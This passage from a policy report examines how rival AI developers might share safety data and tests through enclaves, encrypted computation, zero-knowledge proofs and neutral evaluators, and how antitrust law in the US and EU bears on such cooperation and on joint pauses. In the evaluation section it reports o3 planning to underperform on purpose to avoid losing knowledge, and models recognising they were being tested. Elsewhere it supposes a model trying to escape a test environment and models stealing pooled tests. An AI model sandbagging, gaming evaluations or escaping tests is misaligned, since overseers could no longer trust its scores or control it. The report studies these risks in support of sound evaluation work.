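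Access also depends on the rival's goodwill. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, which both companies called unrelated to the tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two have since come close to agreeing to test each other's models.

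### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can hold both the model and the questions without letting either side read what the other has put in. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that will run the test. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts that software. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
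2. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The processor returns a signed report, called an attestation, which contains that number and a hash of every layer of software on the machine.
3. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, the developer sends its weights through an encrypted connection, and the tester sends its questions.
4. Both parties also submit code, which the other has to approve before it can run.
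5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check the signature. The random number shows that the report is new, since an old report would contain a different one.

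A hash is useful only if the parties know which software it stands for. Ideally they can build the program themselves from the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If even one character of the program has changed, the hashes will differ and neither party should send its data.

The code in step 4 can itself be secret because it may reveal how a developer's model is built, but the tester needs to know that the code will not copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of those functions can send data over a network, so the hidden code can't either.

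### The pilots with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic took part in an early trial of this approach in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on private data, ran the trial. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side risked real secrets. The model was GPT-2, a small public model, and the test data were five rows from a public biology data set.

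The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of that. People spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already available to the public. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI, tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester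 could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's answers.

Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, not about Gemini's safety. They quote an estimate from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, but give no measurement of their own. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

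Google and MLCommons use similar technology in medicine. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

### What an enclave does not protect against

With an enclave, a developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the machine instead of trusting its rival. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless those two collude. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and ran the machine, and its services checked and signed the attestation reports. AVERI therefore had to rely on Google for much of the evidence that Google could not read AVERI's questions.

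The pilot also fell short of the full procedure in two ways. Gemini's software uses Google's own components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders could not rebuild the system and get the same hash.

Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. By attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of these signing keys can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company has.

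Rivals would therefore be wise to use a cloud company that competes with neither of them. Few such companies are large enough, because the three biggest cloud services are run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Larger models would also need more than one chip. The chip in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so it would need at least 13 such chips. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal facts about the model, and that researchers had yet to solve this.

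### Calculating on encrypted questions

Encrypted computation would remove the need to trust a chip. The tester encrypts its questions, the developer runs the model on them without decrypting them, and only the tester can read the answers.

A simple example shows how this is possible. In some encryption schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the original:

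Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Enc(a)ʷ = Enc(w × a)

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, 2 and 3, and the tester's inputs are 4 and 1. The developer receives Enc(4) and Enc(1) and calculates

Enc(4)² × Enc(1)³ = Enc(2 × 4 + 3 × 1) = Enc(11)

The tester decrypts the result and gets 11. The developer has not seen the inputs, and the tester has not seen the weights. But a tester who sent 1 and 0 instead would get back 2, the first weight. Real systems must therefore keep all intermediate results encrypted and reveal only the model's final output.

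Neural networks also need steps that are not simple sums, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Homomorphic encryption can only approximate these steps with long series of additions and multiplications. Secure multi-party computation can calculate them by passing messages between several computers. Both methods are slow, and a language model repeats such steps in every layer for every word.

In 2023, a multi-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours, and running OpenAI's jailbreak test of about 1,200 prompts one answer at a time would take almost three and a half years. Later systems are faster, but the most capable models are far larger than 7 billion weights. Encrypted computation is more realistic for small models, such as the misuse detectors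 from the previous section, or for adding up incident counts.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model earned a particular score:

1. The developer mixes its weights with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the result. This is called a commitment. It does not reveal the weights, but the developer can't switch to other weights later without the hash changing.
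2. The tester sends the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answers, with a proof that the committed weights produced them.
4. The tester checks the proof and marks the answers. If a program can do the marking, the developer can prove the final score as well and keep the answers private.

The tester does not have to repeat the whole calculation, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer says that

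A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The tester picks a random list of numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and multiplies each table by that list alone. B × r is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143). The developer's answer times r is also (63, 143), so it passes. If the developer had given 51 in place of 50, the last number would be 145 and the tester would notice. A wrong answer can pass by luck, but if the tester draws its numbers from a billion possibilities, the chance is at most one in a billion.

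For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes thousands of times less work than the multiplication. The tester can see both tables here, but zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks use related random checks on numbers that stay hidden.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. In 2024 the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,200 prompts would take twelve and a half days, which is slow but much more practical than the encrypted calculation.

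Zero-knowledge proofs protect only the weights, though, because the developer has to see the test questions to run the model on them. The commitment stops the developer from adjusting the model for this test, but the developer could train its next model on the questions, so the tester would need new ones every time. The method is better suited to public tests, where the only doubt is whether the developer has reported its score honestly.

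### What a genuine score leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only how one set of weights did on one test. The developer might submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a different one. To rule this out, the enclave could record a hash of the weights it tested, and the developer's public service could prove it runs weights with the same hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that offers part of this. It runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved.

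An easier check is to ask the tested model and the public one the same ordinary questions and compare their answers. This would expose a crude substitution but might miss a small change. Even if the models are the same, the score may not reflect how the product behaves for customers. The product may have filters that the test left out, as in the 2025 exercise, or tools that give the model more ways to cause harm.

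Developers can also improve a score by trying many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one company had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best result. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 2 points above the true level on average. Secret questions make this harder because the tester has to approve every run and can count them, but they don't stop a developer from training its model on similar questions of its own.

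A model may behave differently when it is being tested. Some of the models in the 2025 exercise concluded, without any hint, that they were being tested. In another case, o3 was told it was taking a test and led to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored too high. In its written reasoning, it planned to get five answers right and the rest wrong, and an enclave would have certified that score as genuine.

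OpenAI discovered this by reading what the model had written, and it also corrected one of its main results by reading transcripts. A program had marked the answers in the jailbreak test. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that marking errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini. In one case, a user posing as a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell prospective tenants to stay professional and follow anti-discrimination law. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants fairly and legally, but the program counted that as a failure because the model had not refused outright.

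Testers therefore need the transcripts as well as the total score. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow what an AI agent did and check their conclusions against the transcript. Enclaves allow testers to read transcripts. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and marked them.

Letting a tester query a model is a bigger concession when the tester is a rival. Thousands of answers, especially if they include the model's reasoning, are useful for distillation, so a rival could copy some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights. The developer could limit the number of questions, but that would make the test less thorough.

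If the developer sees none of the transcripts, it learns that its model failed but not how. The two sides can agree in advance on who receives which results. For instance, the tester could share some of the failed examples and replace those questions before the next test.

### Using a neutral evaluator

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the tester is an outside body that signs a confidentiality agreement and doesn't build competing models. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes. It removed commercially sensitive passages, and those that could help people misuse the models, from the public version. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) explains that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could read everything removed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's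 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published METR's independent review alongside their own conclusions.

Outside evaluators have also tested models before release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did not test each other's unreleased models in 2025. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, but gave the UK AI Security Institute access to it. Within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

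A confidentiality agreement allows a leak to be punished, while an enclave is designed to make one impossible. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just so it could keep its own test questions secret. Evaluators that use an API still have to show their questions to the developer, unless they combine the two methods as AVERI did.

Neutral evaluators also depend on the developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

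A neutral evaluator could collect secret tests from several rival developers and run all of them on each company's model. No developer would see another's questions or the answers another's model gave. Each could still receive transcripts of its own model's failures, with the most sensitive questions removed. Lhasa played a similar role for the drug companies that pooled their animal studies. The evaluator would need strong security, because several developers' tests in one place would attract thieves, including the models under test. NIST already keeps test data hidden in a sealed environment for its new testing programme, to which developers can volunteer their models, but the programme's first tasks concern image analysis. A separate project between NIST and OpenMined is studying how to protect both the developer's model and the data owner's test.

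The largest developers are now planning to create a body that would test their own models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

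## Does antitrust law stand in the way?

American antitrust law probably lets AI developers pool most kinds of safety data, as long as they leave out prices and product plans. Agreeing to delay new models is legally much riskier, even if the motive is safety. People often discuss the two together, partly because a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect both.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

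Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company acting alone, so it does not stop a developer from deciding by itself to hold back a model.

Courts use two tests for agreements between competitors, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, are illegal per se. A plaintiff only has to prove that such an agreement exists, and its benefits are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

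A case under the rule of reason usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have had the same benefit.

If developers exchanged launch dates to schedule joint safety tests, a plaintiff could argue that a neutral tester could have drawn up the schedule and kept the dates secret.

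Companies also have to worry about private lawsuits, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the damages. If customers lost $100 million, the companies would owe $300 million. State attorneys general can sue too, whatever the federal government decides. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that the prospect of years in court deters companies even from agreements that courts might uphold.

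### When does an exchange of information become unlawful?

An exchange of information can be evidence of a secret deal on prices. It can also be unlawful in itself if it weakens competition. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court noted that exchanging even price data can make a market more efficient. Courts therefore judge an exchange on its own under the rule of reason, and four things matter most:

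- Content: prices, costs, output and business plans are the most sensitive. A fault in a model is usually less so, unless it shows when the model will be ready.
- Age: old figures are less useful than current ones for predicting what a rival will do next.
- Detail: an industry average reveals less than one company's figures.
- Market concentration: the fewer the companies, the easier it is for them to coordinate.

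Two early Supreme Court cases about the timber trade show how much the detail and age of shared data matter. In 1921 the Court ruled against a hardwood association whose 365 members reported every sale, including the buyer's name, and received reports on one another's business. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to circulate average costs and figures on past sales that did not identify customers.

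Using an intermediary does not make an exchange lawful. In 2001 a federal appeals court let a case proceed against 14 oil companies that had exchanged salary data with the help of an outside consultant. The plaintiff said that the companies employed 80 to 90% of the industry's workforce and that the exchange held down pay.

Federal antitrust guidance for health care, which lawyers also used in other industries, once described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. An outside body had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none of them could account for more than 25% of it, and readers could not be able to identify anyone's figures. The government withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it is still useful for seeing what antitrust officials once considered safe.

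Few companies make frontier AI models. In March 2026 a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem and counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five companies can compete fiercely, but with so few, each could guess a good deal about the others from a total of their combined data.

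### A pooled count of incidents

A total of confidential figures from six AI developers would meet most of the old antitrust conditions for sharing information in health care, as long as the neutral organisations that calculate it wait more than three months before publishing it.

The 25% limit would be harder to meet because serious incidents are rare. In the earlier example, developer A had three of the group's four failures, or 75%, even though every developer ran the same number of tests.

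Learning a rival's safety results is less worrying than learning its prices, because a company cannot work out what to charge from knowing that a rival's model failed three times. Results for unreleased models are more sensitive. A sudden rise in failures could suggest that a rival's launch will be late, and a company might then feel less pressure to improve its own product or cut its price. Developers could wait until a model is on sale before adding its results to the total, but that would delay any safety warning.

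Written incident reports contain more detail, but much of it has nothing to do with competition. Other developers could learn from the false police tip, for example, without hearing about Anthropic's customers, costs or future products. A neutral reader could remove such information before passing on the lesson.

Testing a rival's unreleased model is legally harder, because the results can reveal the timing and abilities of its next product. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. The neutral evaluator described earlier would reduce the risk.

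### A joint misuse detector

Courts would probably treat a jointly trained misuse detector as joint research and judge it under the rule of reason. The main benefit would be a better detector than any one developer could train. The harm would depend on what else the developers agreed to do:

- If they promised to use only the joint detector, they would stop competing to build a better one.
- If they all agreed to block the same requests, customers would lose the choice between more and less cautious products.
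- If they refused to let smaller developers use the detector, those developers might find it harder to compete. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down a news agency's rules that let member newspapers block their competitors from joining.

Private heads like MELLODDY's would avoid the second problem. Each developer would also be wise to decide on its own how to handle abusive accounts it shares with rivals. Warning a rival about a suspicious account is less risky than agreeing with rivals to refuse service to its owner.

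### An agreement to delay releases

A joint delay restricts what customers can buy. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without examining the reasons for them. Felstead cites NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), where the Supreme Court stated this principle but applied the rule of reason because sports teams must cooperate to have any games to sell. AI developers could not easily make the same argument, because each can produce its models alone.

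The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the delay. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. They start again once they have reduced the danger to an agreed level. Felstead compares three versions:

| Form of pause | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
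|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, so each decides for itself | Low |
| Run by an auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | They promise one another to stop | High, and possibly illegal per se |

A voluntary pause is the safest legally, but a developer that stops alone may lose its lead. A formal pause is more likely to hold because the companies can check whether the others have stopped and penalise those that have not. However, the terms that allow these checks and penalties would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

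Companies may not be able to justify a delay on safety grounds even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the company, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

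Sharing a warning is different from agreeing how to respond to it. Suppose developer A tells B that a training method made its model try to escape from a test environment. If B then decides alone to delay its model, it has not agreed to restrict output. But if the two had promised beforehand that they would both stop after such a warning, that would be an agreement to restrict output. A court can infer an unwritten promise from the circumstances, so B would be wise to record its own reasons for the delay.

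OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AI with general human-level abilities before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead thinks carrying out this promise could break the Sherman Act, because the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. The promise to stop competing might be lawful by itself, as OpenAI's own decision.

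A lawsuit is already testing how far antitrust law lets AI companies coordinate. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported it the same day. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on September 18. They argue that the leaders' statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make AI subscriptions less valuable.

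The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Publicly welcoming a rival's idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than promising to stop on a particular date. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and the law generally protects joint lobbying.

### What federated methods change

Federated learning and secure aggregation reduce how much detail rivals exchange, which should help them under the rule of reason. But the rivals have still agreed to cooperate, and the result they share can be harmful even if the inputs are hidden. If five developers used secure aggregation to average their planned prices, none would see another's price, but all would have a figure to match.

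Keeping each company's data private may not resolve antitrust concerns if the shared model helps rivals coordinate. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, arguing that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them align their rents. The landlords did not have to read one another's leases for the software to do this. Federated training could have produced similar recommendations while keeping the leases on each landlord's own computers.

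In a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025, RealPage agreed that any confidential data it used to train its models would be at least 12 months old. The case continued against landlords, and the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Daniel Glad, a department official, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

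A misuse detector is much less troubling than a rent-setting tool, because it flags prompts that look dangerous. Developers could still ask Glad's two questions about it. They should remove any customers' names or plans for unreleased products from the training data, and they should keep the detector's results away from sales staff.

Secrecy can make it harder to show that a project is lawful. MELLODDY's companies hid even the combined result from the server's operator. AI developers may be better off letting a neutral operator see their combined result and record what they exchange, because otherwise only the competitors themselves could confirm what was shared.

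### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a project alone. One covered projects whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The other covered research projects if at least three independent rivals outside the project could do comparable research.

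A project with every leading AI developer would probably have failed both tests. Failing them would not have made the project illegal, but its members would have needed to show that its benefits outweighed any harm. A project with two developers might have passed the second test, but it would have had less safety data.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that the agencies neither replaced them nor suggested that they would.

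In February 2026 the agencies invited comments on possible new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on the update. In November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI.

In the meantime, companies have had to rely on general statements. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted to make sure that companies did not break the law through "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

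### Ways to get protection now

Companies can send the Justice Department a written description of a plan, and the department states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 it issued a favourable letter for TruSTAR, a platform for companies to share cyberattack reports anonymously. A platform for sharing AI incident reports could work in much the same way.

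A letter covers only the plan in the request, and it does not prevent customers or states from suing. The department can also change its mind later. The companies would probably have to explain their plan in public, because the department normally publishes both the request and its answer.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives companies some protection in court by requiring judges to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

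The act defines joint research broadly enough to include running experiments, testing prototypes and collecting research information, so Felstead thinks well-designed safety projects could qualify. A joint detector seems a good candidate. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, which would rule out a joint delay. It also excludes exchanges of sales, cost or price information that the project does not reasonably need.

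The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection where it applies, because it exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. It covers information about methods of defeating a security control, which could include some jailbreaks, but it may not cover accidents that involve no attacker.

The act is in force but due to expire on December 11. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. A permanent exchange of AI safety data would be hard to build on a law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods.

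### The bill before Congress

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. A companion bill in the House had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

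The bill would give AI developers an affirmative defence. They could still be sued, but they would win if they proved they had met its conditions. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese companies that copy American models. It says that developers are often the first to notice such attacks but hesitate to coordinate because the law protects cyber threat-sharing but has no equivalent for AI.

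The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also covers coordinated limits on developing, training and testing AI. Before starting such limits, companies would have to give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions. A company that received information from a rival would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

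*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security risks. Tim Schnabel also endorsed the bill, as president of the Law Reform Institute, in an announcement from Senator Banks's office (2026). Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI added that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

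That is a good argument for protecting the exchange of warnings. A joint delay is a larger exception to competition law and may need stronger safeguards, such as a time limit or government approval. In March, Felstead had proposed a similar amendment to the research act, which would allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to specific dangers. Congress could also order developers to stop work on a model that fails a particular test. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

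### European rules

European Union law also separates agreements that are harmful by nature from those whose effects need closer study. Article 101 of the treaty that governs the EU's competition policy prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their "object or effect". Exchanging planned prices normally belongs to the first group. A company can defend an agreement by showing that it meets four conditions:

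- It improves production or promotes technical progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

In 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies in Europe have more recent guidance than those in the United States. Under the guidelines, the assessment of an information exchange depends on the content, age and detail of the information and on market conditions, much as it does in American courts. The guidelines also recommend practical safeguards, such as having sensitive data handled by an independent trustee or by a small team that stays out of commercial decisions.

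A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. It generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. A project with all the leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit in some markets and would have to meet the four conditions instead.

A European case involved both lawful and unlawful cooperation on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies could make cars cleaner than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their other technical cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the filler opening for the cleaning fluid.

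The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that register the same substance to share results from tests on vertebrate animals, so that nobody repeats the tests. The companies must still avoid exchanging prices or sales plans. A similar law for AI could require developers to share certain test results without permitting a joint slowdown.

### What the drug companies did

MELLODDY's design would help under either system, because the companies hid their assays from one another, used their own predictions as they liked and relied on an operator that did not compete with them. Its ten members did not include large competitors such as Pfizer, Roche and Eli Lilly. A group of six AI developers would make up a much larger share of its industry.

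Public money does not exempt a project from competition law, so the drug companies had to comply despite their EU grant. They had an easier case than AI developers might have, because they helped each other make predictions early in research, years before a product could reach the market. They did not agree on which drugs to develop or when to sell them.

Other drug projects have used the American routes to protection. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit through which drug companies collaborate on research data and software, notified the government under the joint research act in 2009. In July 2020 the Justice Department issued a business review letter to Eli Lilly, Amgen, AstraZeneca and three other companies that wanted to exchange information about factories for making COVID-19 antibodies. The plan covered manufacturing capacity, supplies and materials, but not the prices of treatments.

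The 2020 letter shows that the department can approve a sensitive exchange quickly in an emergency. The department had set up a faster procedure for COVID-19 projects and aimed to answer within seven days of receiving the necessary information. AI developers could ask for a similar procedure when a serious fault affects several models at once.

### The dispute over an exemption

In a September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Anthropic had already argued that developers willing to pause need some assurance that their rivals will stop too.

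The companies disagreed about how urgent this was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. His view is reasonable for much of the safety data they could share, but less convincing for a binding promise to slow down.

Congress had considered the idea before the essay appeared. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support one, because he feared that such powerful companies would collude and stifle competition, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI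 and Google made illegal agreement*.

FTC chair Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption because they were also asking for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he described the requested rules as barriers that would protect established companies from new competitors. He said that adding an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but he runs one of the two agencies that would have to write any new guidance.

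The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", a business term for building an advantage that keeps competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one covering certain conversations. The charge is stronger against the broad version. A small developer might struggle to catch up if the leading companies agreed on development rules that suited themselves, but it would lose little if they only told one another about a dangerous fault, especially if they told everyone else too.

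Some critics think the companies don't need the antitrust exemption for their stated purpose. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is friendlier to the companies in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but he also thinks they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

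Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, so their answers covered more than data sharing. Many thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation but wanted the agencies to issue guidance or timely business review letters.

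One expert doubted that the rule of reason could do this for a slowdown. Weighing safety against lost competition may conflict with the Professional Engineers decision, and if judges did it for safety, they might have to do it for many other social goals. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But agency guidance could not overrule the Supreme Court.

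Another expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One example is a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic alternative. They argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire and won by 394 votes to 390. The Court upheld the verdict against them.

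Still, the experts suggested a standards body as one option for AI. The joint research act also limits the damages such bodies can owe, but only if their procedures are open and balanced, and the limit does not cover the companies that take part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore still face some antitrust risk from the safety body they are planning, particularly if they used its tests to keep competitors out.

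## Why would a company contribute honestly and trust what its rivals contribute?

Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that a company that put a lot of data into MELLODDY "didn't get much out", while one that put in a little got more. AI developers would face the same imbalance if they pooled red-teaming prompts. Incident reports raise a harder problem, because a developer can leave out the worst ones.

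### Why the largest contributor gains least

Suppose three developers test misuse detectors on the same 100 attacks. The result depends on whose data trained the detector:

| Training data from | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 50 |
| C | 20 |
| A and B | 80 |
| A and C | 66 |
| B and C | 58 |
| A, B and C | 84 |

If all three receive the joint detector, A catches 24 more attacks, B catches 34 more and C catches 64 more. A used to catch three times as many as C, but now they catch the same number. If customers choose partly on safety, A has helped a rival compete for them.

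The Shapley value, from game theory, measures each developer's contribution as the average amount it adds over every order in which the three could join. A adds 60 in the two orders where it joins first, 30 when it joins second, after B, 46 when it joins second, after C, and 26 in the two orders where it joins last. The average over all six orders is 248/6, or about 41.3.

| Developer | Gain from joining | Shapley value |
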